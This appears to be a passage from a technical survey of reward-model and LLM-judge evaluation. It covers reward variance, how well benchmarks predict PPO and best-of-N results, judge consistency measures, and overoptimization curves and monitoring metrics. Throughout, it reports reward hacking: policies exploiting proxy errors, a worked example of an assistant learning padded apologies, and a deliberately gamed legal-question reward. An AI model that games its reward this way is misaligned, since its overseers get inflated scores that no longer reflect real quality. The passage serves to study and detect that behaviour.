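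Putting both models on the same scale wouldn't help, since their scores already span the same range. The flat model uses nearly all of that range to separate readable from unreadable text, and this policy has already learned to write readable text. If the policy still wrote unreadable text half the time, the flat model's variance would be 0.95, twice the wide model's.

Razin and colleagues prove that training stays slow. Low variance shrinks the higher derivatives of the training objective along with the gradient, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where learning speeds up. The time needed to raise the average proxy or true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). This lower bound is about six times as large for the flat model.

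For a simplified policy, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one, if the inaccurate model singles out one good response. Which of two reward models trains a policy faster can also depend on the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

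### Experiments with accurate but flat rewards

To test this, Razin and colleagues used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then normalised the scores and trained the policy with each reward model.

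| Training pairs written by the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (squeezed ArmoRM scores) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. On UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Even training on ArmoRM's unsqueezed scores, which had a variance of 0.256, at first raised the true reward more slowly than training on one of the proxies. But with longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled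 off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the proxy's errors.

These correlations come from six reward models, one of them designed to break the link with accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always a negative predictor. In the five models trained on preference pairs, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together, so their effects can't be separated in those five.

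The last two columns of the table are the most relevant to monitoring. The reward model trained without the policy's responses performed best of the five on UltraFeedback and worst on those responses. Reward models with this pattern of results were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance does not guarantee a large rise in true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. The best of the four reward models differed between starting policies.

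### RewardBench 2 in selection and in training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and checked it against both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which lowers the risk that a model has already trained on them. In most domains the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% rather than 50%, as it would with pairs. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

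For best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 candidate answers to each question in seven standard tests. They then scored 113 reward models by the quality of the candidates they picked. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Using a fairly weak generator helped, because stronger ones got most answers right and left less for a reward model to choose between. The correlation may therefore not carry over to a strong production model.

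The training experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm, with 17 reward models and the same Tulu model as the starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
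| Three made deliberately weak | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on preference data from other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best selection results, but PPO with them barely improved on the starting policy. Among the nine reward models from the policy's own family, benchmark scores spanned 19 points but results after training spanned only about one, and the model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 when the three deliberately weak models are excluded. Benchmark scores can therefore reveal a broken reward model, but they did not usefully rank the working ones.

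Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with several other accuracy benchmarks. They advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The paper's PPO figures come from the best checkpoint across a range of settings. A team that trains past the best checkpoint, or can't tell which one is best, may see larger differences between reward models than the paper reports.

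### Two studies from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that accuracy only loosely predicts policy performance. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, and measured how much of the achievable improvement a policy gained from an imperfect proxy. Accuracy's rank correlation with this improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

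They also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's errors were pure random noise. With normally distributed scores and noise, the share of any gain in proxy score that is real, on average, simplifies to

real share = cos²(π × accuracy).

At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain would be real, but only half would be real at 75% and a fifth at 65%. This relationship didn't hold reliably in practice, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of even a small fall in accuracy. In some pairings the true score hardly dropped under heavy selection, but in others with similar accuracy it clearly declined, probably because the errors were systematic.

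Their results give mixed support for on-policy pairs. Testing accuracy on responses from the policy's own starting model raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test paired a top-ranked response with a middling one. PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, so a reward model's ability to tell good responses apart matters more than its ability to reject bad ones.

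Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations, a reward model benchmark containing 16,038 human preference pairs and a second set of responses with checkable answers. To validate it, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of nine reward models. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine reward models, all of them popular, produced a policy that users rated no higher than the original.

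Accuracy on the human pairs predicted the final ratings better than the other measures tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted them even better, at up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any one weak area. Among these top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings.

With nine models, however, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the figure is biased upward because it was picked as the best of many measures. Frick and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs that the reward model had labelled in advance. This made the reward model's flaws less harmful, because the policy could not search for new errors as it does under PPO.

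### Tests on trained policies in 2026

Newer experiments have mostly weakened the case that benchmark accuracy predicts how a reward model performs in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

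Their explanation is that accuracy counts every error equally. If a reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, training usually makes that response less likely. Underrating a mediocre response can help. In one of their simulations, the best response is worth 1, a common mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. With exact scores, the policy first stalls on the mediocre response. When the reward model wrongly gives that response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't penalize errors below the policy's average score. It usually predicted training performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

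*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives a starker example with judges that explain each preference before stating it. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B 88.5. Each judge was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of reasoning, coding and general ability.

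The difference showed in the judges' explanations. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. A typical unsound reason is preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested in training, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's final performance at 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that required both the right verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison covers few judges, several of them trained with the paper's proposed method, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them.

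A reward model that scores higher on a fixed set can even produce a worse policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attached small classifiers to the internal states of four Qwen3 models to predict whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric. They used each resulting judge as the reward for training the same policy, which scored 0.232 before training.

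| Judge size (parameters) | F1 on a fixed set | Trained policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

In a small sample taken late in training, the largest judge gave almost identical rewards to all four responses to a prompt, which fits the variance argument. But Xie and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that in its standard form divides rewards by their spread within each group. Small differences then still produce full-sized updates, so the harm may have come from amplified noise rather than slow learning. Each judge had only one training run, and the policy scores are uncertain by about 0.07 either way, so the order of the middle two is uncertain.

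Benchmarks closer to the intended use may predict better, but the evidence so far is limited. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly than those of other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO results for personalised responses. For counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That gap is too small to show which benchmark predicts better, and the results were measured by similarity to a human counsellor's wording rather than by benefit to the client.

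### Reading the benchmark score of a reward model in use

If a team reruns a fixed benchmark every month on a reward model whose weights haven't changed, the score will stay the same. A steady score confirms that the team is still running the same model, but it doesn't show whether the policy has learned to exploit that model.

A fall in the score means something in the evaluator has changed, such as its weights, its prompt or the software that runs it. How much the fall matters depends on how the evaluator is used. In best-of-N selection, where benchmark scores track results closely, a ten-point fall is a good reason to go back to the old version. In PPO training, the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that a fall from 68 to 58 may make no visible difference, while a fall to 40 probably would. Even a gain of several points can come with a worse policy, for example when a team moves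 its reward model to a new base model.

Like the anchor set, a fixed benchmark can miss exploits that the policy learns later. Suppose the bank's reward model orders 90% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 30% of pairs in which the worse reply has the longer apology. If such pairs make up 5% of the benchmark, the model's benchmark accuracy is 87%. As training teaches the assistant to apologise, such pairs grow to half of those the policy generates. The model's accuracy on the policy's pairs then falls to 60%, while its benchmark accuracy stays at 87%.

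When the team labels fresh pairs to catch this decline, it should include many comparisons between good and middling replies. Reward variance needs no labels, so the team can compute it at every training step. But it also shrinks when the policy settles on one kind of reply, whether those replies are good or bad.

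## Measuring a judge's consistency without human labels

When human labels are scarce, a team can score the same replies more than once and check how much the verdicts vary. The common measures differ in what the team changes between scorings.

| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the run | Judge, prompt, reply | The judge gives the same verdict again |
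| Intraclass correlation | Only the run | Judge, prompt, reply | Replies differ by much more than the judge's noise |
| Agreement among judges | The judge model | Rubric, reply | The judges apply the rubric in the same way |
| Marginal reliability | Small details of the prompt | Judge model, reply | Estimated differences in quality are large compared with the uncertainty about them |

None of these involves a correct answer, so all four can be high for a judge that is wrong.

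### Repeated scoring by one judge

Repeatability is how often an evaluator gives the same verdict when it scores the same item again. For pairwise verdicts, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the opposite, the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs).

A judge's flip rate on a question is the share of repeated runs that disagree with its majority verdict, so a judge that prefers reply A in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the instability came from a minority of questions. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Raising that agreement to 95% required a majority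 vote over 11 runs.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though the rate for one question stayed at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model. Position bias is another possible cause, because the order of the two responses varied at random between runs. With random ordering, a deterministic judge that always picked the first response would flip about half the time. A team can measure noise alone by keeping the order fixed and testing for position bias separately.

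For numerical scores, counting exact matches is a poor measure. It treats a 7 followed by an 8 as a failure, but gives full marks to a judge that scores everything 7. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares variances instead:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between repeat scores of the same reply).

At 1, repeat scores are identical and all the variation comes from the replies. Near 0, almost all of it is noise.

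Yagubyan's judges also scored each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Pooling both judges, Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within questions and 55.3% to differences between questions. The within-question variance was 0.359, which implies a between-question variance of about 0.444. The within-question standard deviation was therefore 0.6, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The two competing responses differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If all the within-question variance were random, averaging four scores would cut it to 0.09 and raise the reliability to 0.83.

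However, the 44.7% probably overstates the randomness. The two ICCs imply noise shares of 42% and 23%, and pooling the noise of two judges can't produce a share higher than both. The within-question figure probably also includes real differences between the two responses or between the two judges.

Yagubyan also made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If the responses had varied more in quality, with a between-question variance of 4, the same noise would have given a reliability of 0.92.

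### Why a repeatable judge can be wrong

In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first answer ignores quality, yet its verdicts are perfectly repeatable when the order of the answers stays fixed.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar gap in two small judges that each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times per response. Llama 3 8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so noisy labels don't explain the judges' low correlations. Llama, the more repeatable judge, was also the less accurate, scoring responses 23 points too high on average.

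Rewording the question doesn't expose every stable error either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of finance questions, for example with the options reordered or the question paraphrased, and scored the consistency of each model's answers from 0 to 1. Consistency was at least 0.8 for 60% of the wrong answers, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The models were answering questions rather than judging replies, but a judge that has to check facts can be wrong just as consistently.

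### Agreement among several judges

A panel of different models can expose errors that only one of them makes. The usual agreement coefficients are kappa for each pair of judges and Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same response on 22 of the 29 questions (kappa = 0.51), so about a quarter of the outcomes depended on which model judged.

Comparing a panel's answers can't reveal errors that its members share. The two models in the finance study shared 159 consistent errors, which Zhang and colleagues estimated was 3.5 times the number expected if the models failed independently. Some overlap is natural because hard questions are hard for every model, but it still made the models' agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

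Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether teams can use disagreement on a panel to improve a rubric. They split each rubric into separate clauses and had five judges from three providers apply them to a development set. An editor model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random.

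Han and Kim preregistered four hypotheses, the metrics and the statistical tests in a version-controlled protocol before they ran the evaluation or extracted its human labels. They did this without an outside registry, and they list the changes they made before the evaluation began, such as replacing one judge. A change in alpha counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The experiment used 129,770 judge requests on three datasets with existing human ratings. The table gives the nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

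| Dataset | Alpha among judges, against the original rubric | Alpha among judges, against the random edits | Agreement with humans, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
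| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and random edits produced almost none of that gain. Disagreement had therefore identified clauses that the judges read differently. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably improve. On HealthBench, agreement with humans fell, but the drop was not significant after correction for nine tests. The edits there covered only 5 of 34 criteria, so any effect was bound to be small.

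Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear clause has several readings, and an editor without labels can't know which one the human raters had in mind. After the rewrite, the whole panel may adopt a different reading. In a secondary comparison, human agreement was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones on all three datasets, although the interval for every difference included zero. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to determine what they mean.

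The study can't rule out a small benefit, because the interval on SummEval includes gains in human agreement of up to 0.021. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured edits that those three judges would read alike.

### Marginal reliability from item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, explains exam results by estimating each student's ability and the properties of each question. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). Reward models apply the same function to the difference between two scores.

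Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the idea to judges. The reply takes the place of the student, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the exam questions. Seven judges scored each item with the original prompt and three altered copies, which had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The model for the scores is

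P(prompt p gives reply j a score of at least k) = σ(α_p × (θ_j − β_pk)).

Here θ_j is the quality of the reply, β_pk is the quality needed for a score of k, and α_p is how sharply the prompt separates good replies from bad ones. The model estimates θ_j from one judge's scores alone, so θ_j is quality as that judge rates it.

Fitting the model gives each reply an estimated quality, θ̂_j, and a variance, s_j², that expresses the uncertainty about it. Marginal reliability is

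ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average s²).

Suppose three replies have estimated qualities of −1, 0 and 1, each with an uncertainty variance of 0.2. The variance of the estimates is 0.67, so ρ is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.2), or 0.77.

Choi and colleagues use ρ alongside C_V, a measure of prompt sensitivity, in the first phase of a two-phase diagnosis. For each prompt, they take the replies that received the same score, compute how much the estimated quality varies among them, and average over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of these averages across the four prompts, divided by their mean. A judge passes if C_V is below 0.1 and ρ is above 0.7. A high C_V with an acceptable ρ suggests that the prompt wording is the problem. They take a low ρ to mean that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Both measures are needed, since four equally noisy prompts could have a C_V near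 zero.

The second phase needs human ratings and applies only to judges that pass the first. One measure compares how widely the judge and the humans separate their best-rated and worst-rated replies. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human estimates.

No judge met both first-phase thresholds on every criterion. More detailed instructions tended to lower C_V, and asking the judge to reason before scoring often lowered it further. But meeting the thresholds doesn't guarantee close agreement with people. GPT-4o met them comfortably when rating the verbosity of chat replies, with a C_V of 0.04 and a ρ of 0.83, but the correlation between its ratings and human ratings was only 0.31.

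The gap was larger for judges of generated images. Their ρ ran from 0.80 to 0.96, the highest of any task group, while their correlations with human ratings were all between −0.25 and 0.22. These judges did fail the first phase, but the reason was their sensitivity to prompt wording.

The Wasserstein distance would not reliably have exposed the problem in the second phase, because it compares overall distributions of scores rather than the scores of individual replies. A judge could rank every reply in the opposite order to the humans and still have a distance of zero. Choi and colleagues found no clear difference in this distance between text and image tasks, even though correlations with human ratings were far lower for images.

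### How the scored replies affect the coefficient

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three other statistics from educational testing that need neither labels nor repeated scoring. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdict on every checklist point was known, and the judge got 4.7% of them wrong. Zhu computed each statistic twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the correct ones. If an error-free scorer gets about the same value as the judge, the statistic gives little information about the judge.

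The first warning concerns KR-20, which measures how well the points of a checklist agree in ranking the answers. With K points,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores),

where p is the share of answers that satisfy a given point. It was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the error-free scorer. A team that read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would mostly be describing the answers and the checklist. The closeness of the two values is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised its coefficient. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered it to about 0.47.

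KR-20 depends heavily on how much the scored items vary. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The average KR-20 rose from 0.01 for very similar answers to 0.68 for very different ones. A judge with a 20% error rate on varied answers got almost the same KR-20 (0.457) as a judge with a 10% error rate on less varied ones (0.451).

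The dependability index Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, though a team might mistake it for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five points, the judge made the correct decision 92.8% of the time but had an index of 0.60, while the error-free scorer had an index of 0.54.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy, the subject of the third warning, treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and estimates the probability that a pass or fail on them would match the result on the whole set. At the same pass mark, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the error-free scorer. The measure is useful for deciding whether a checklist is long enough, but it doesn't give the judge's error rate.

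The experiment used one judge, and only 13 questions had usable results, so the exact values may not carry over. The dependence on spread is much more general. It also affects the ICC and marginal reliability, and is the basis of Zhu's criticism of Choi and colleagues. Zhu credits them with varying the prompt, which does provide information about the judge, but objects to reading a ρ below 0.7 as a lack of capability. In the earlier example, replies with qualities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the same uncertainty would have a ρ of 0.45 instead of 0.77. The judge would fail the test because the replies were more alike. (The fitted model standardises the quality scale, so in practice the narrower spread would appear as greater uncertainty, but ρ would still fall.)

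The June 2026 version of the paper by Choi and colleagues predates this criticism. The criticism affects the paper's comparisons between judges less than its fixed threshold, because all seven judges scored the same items. But two of the paper's results support Zhu. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when they rated whether dialogue responses were understandable, which suggests that the responses or the yes-or-no scale caused the low scores, rather than seven separate failures of capability. And for ratings of how engaging a response was, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ρ rose from 0.78 to 0.92 when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, although the model's underlying capability hadn't changed.

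Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any reliability coefficient. A team with some labels should also compute the coefficient on the correct verdicts and report the judge's error rates. In this case, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing points but rejected only 0.1% of points that were present.

A team without labels can have the judge score the same replies with several paraphrases of its instructions, and report how much variance the wording adds. This works even for a judge that never changes its verdict under a fixed prompt, but three paraphrases are too few for a precise figure. In Zhu's simulations of such a judge, reliability averaged 0.87 across studies, but most single studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99.

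### What a fall in consistency shows

When a yes-or-no question has one correct answer, a judge that changes its verdict between two runs must be wrong in one of them. The judge's error rate, averaged over the two runs, is therefore at least half the disagreement rate. If disagreement rises from 4% to 20% of items, this minimum rises from 2% to 10%. A judge that never changes its verdict can still have any error rate.

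Inconsistency also helps a team decide which items to label first. In the finance study, the models were wrong on 34% of the questions where their consistency was below 0.8, compared with 6% of the rest. Labelling only the inconsistent cases would miss the 60% of errors that the models made consistently.

As with an anchor set, the team can attribute a fall in the ICC to the judge only if it rescores the same items with the same settings. On live traffic, the ICC can fall because the product has improved. Suppose the noise variance of the bank's judge stays at 0.36, but the assistant stops writing very bad replies and the variance between replies drops from 1.44 to 0.36. The ICC then falls from 0.80 to 0.50, although the judge is as precise as before. The team can avoid this false alarm by plotting the noise variance itself.

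The measures can also move in opposite directions, so a team that tracks only agreement among judges can miss a drop in one judge's repeatability. When Han and Kim rewrote the disputed clauses for SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another, but the share of Claude Opus 5.5's repeat runs that gave different scores rose from 8.6% to 11.3%.

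## Comparing the evaluator's score with a more trusted score during training

A judge can score every reply consistently while the policy it trains learns to exploit it. A team can catch this by comparing the judge's scores with more trusted reference scores on the policy's latest outputs throughout training. Reference scores usually take too many resources to serve as the reward itself, but a team can collect them for occasional checks. Unlike signals from inside the models, which need no reference score, this comparison directly tests whether a higher reward still means a better output.

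### The curves of 2022

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, in place of human raters. In each pair of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy using best-of-N selection or PPO. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

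They plotted the scores against d = √KL, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gain R in reference score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the reference score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues link the shortfall in α to random noise in the proxy, which makes some of the selection favor noise instead of better outputs. They link β mostly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

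The peak follows from setting the slope of each curve to zero:

best-of-N: d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × d

Suppose α is 0.6 for both methods, and β is 0.12 for best-of-N and 0.2 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 0.75. This KL divergence corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 candidates, since the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. If a better reward model lowered β for reinforcement learning from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak would move to a KL divergence of about 400. A KL limit that suited one project may therefore be far too strict or too loose for the next.

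KL divergence also cannot replace the reference score. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. In their runs, penalizing KL divergence had an effect like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the reference score at a given KL divergence, and it widened the gap between the proxy and reference scores.

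The same curve has also appeared in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, and used GPT-4's judgments as the more trusted score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the resulting win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

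Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99,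 although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. More data therefore raises the limit slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%. The researchers tested the formula by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, so it is still unknown whether it holds for policies in training or for human preferences.

### Gap, correlation and regret gap

A team in the middle of a training run doesn't know α and β. It needs a number that it can update at every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). The simplest is the **gap**:

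gap = mean proxy score − mean reference score, on the same outputs.

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so the gap between the two scores is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and also rescaled the proxy models' scores. The gap is also subject to sampling error. If the difference between the two scores on a single reply has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap averaged over 100 replies has a standard error of 0.15 points.

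Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use two other measures. The first is a **rolling correlation** between proxy and reference scores over the most recent outputs. They expect a value near 1 from a healthy reward and a drift towards zero or below from an exploited one. The second is the **regret gap**:

regret gap = (rise in proxy score since the start) − a × (rise in reference score since the start).

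The factor a is the covariance of the two smoothed scores divided by the variance of the reference score, both computed over the first 10% of training. It estimates how much the proxy score changed with each one-point change in the reference score during this period, when the two are assumed to have still moved together.

Suppose the bank trains its assistant on a judge's grades and has people grade a sample of replies at nine checkpoints. In the table below, the correlation is calculated over the latest three checkpoints. The regret gap uses a = 2, which is set from the first three.

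| Checkpoint | Judge | People | Gap | Correlation | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 1.3 | −0.33 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 | −0.60 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.6 |

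The gap and the correlation conflict at two checkpoints. At checkpoint 4 the gap has grown to 0.6, enough to trigger an alarm set at 0.5, but the correlation is perfect and the assistant is at its best. The judge's score overstates a real improvement. By checkpoint 8 the correlation has returned to 1.00 because both scores are falling, and a team that watched only the correlation would conclude that the problem had gone away. The gap is still high but has stopped growing, so it doesn't show that the replies are getting worse either.

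The regret gap works better in both stretches. It stays at zero while the judge exaggerates at a constant rate, and it keeps rising as the replies deteriorate. But this depends on a, which the team has to estimate from a short early period. The human grades are the clearest evidence of decline in every case, so the team should plot them next to any number derived from them.

### The measures in a run that went wrong

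Sahoo and Shenk tried their measures on a deliberately bad reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. Because this reward is a hand-written formula, the experiment shows how the measures behave rather than how a learned evaluator fails. Overall accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which probably cut many off before the model gave an answer.

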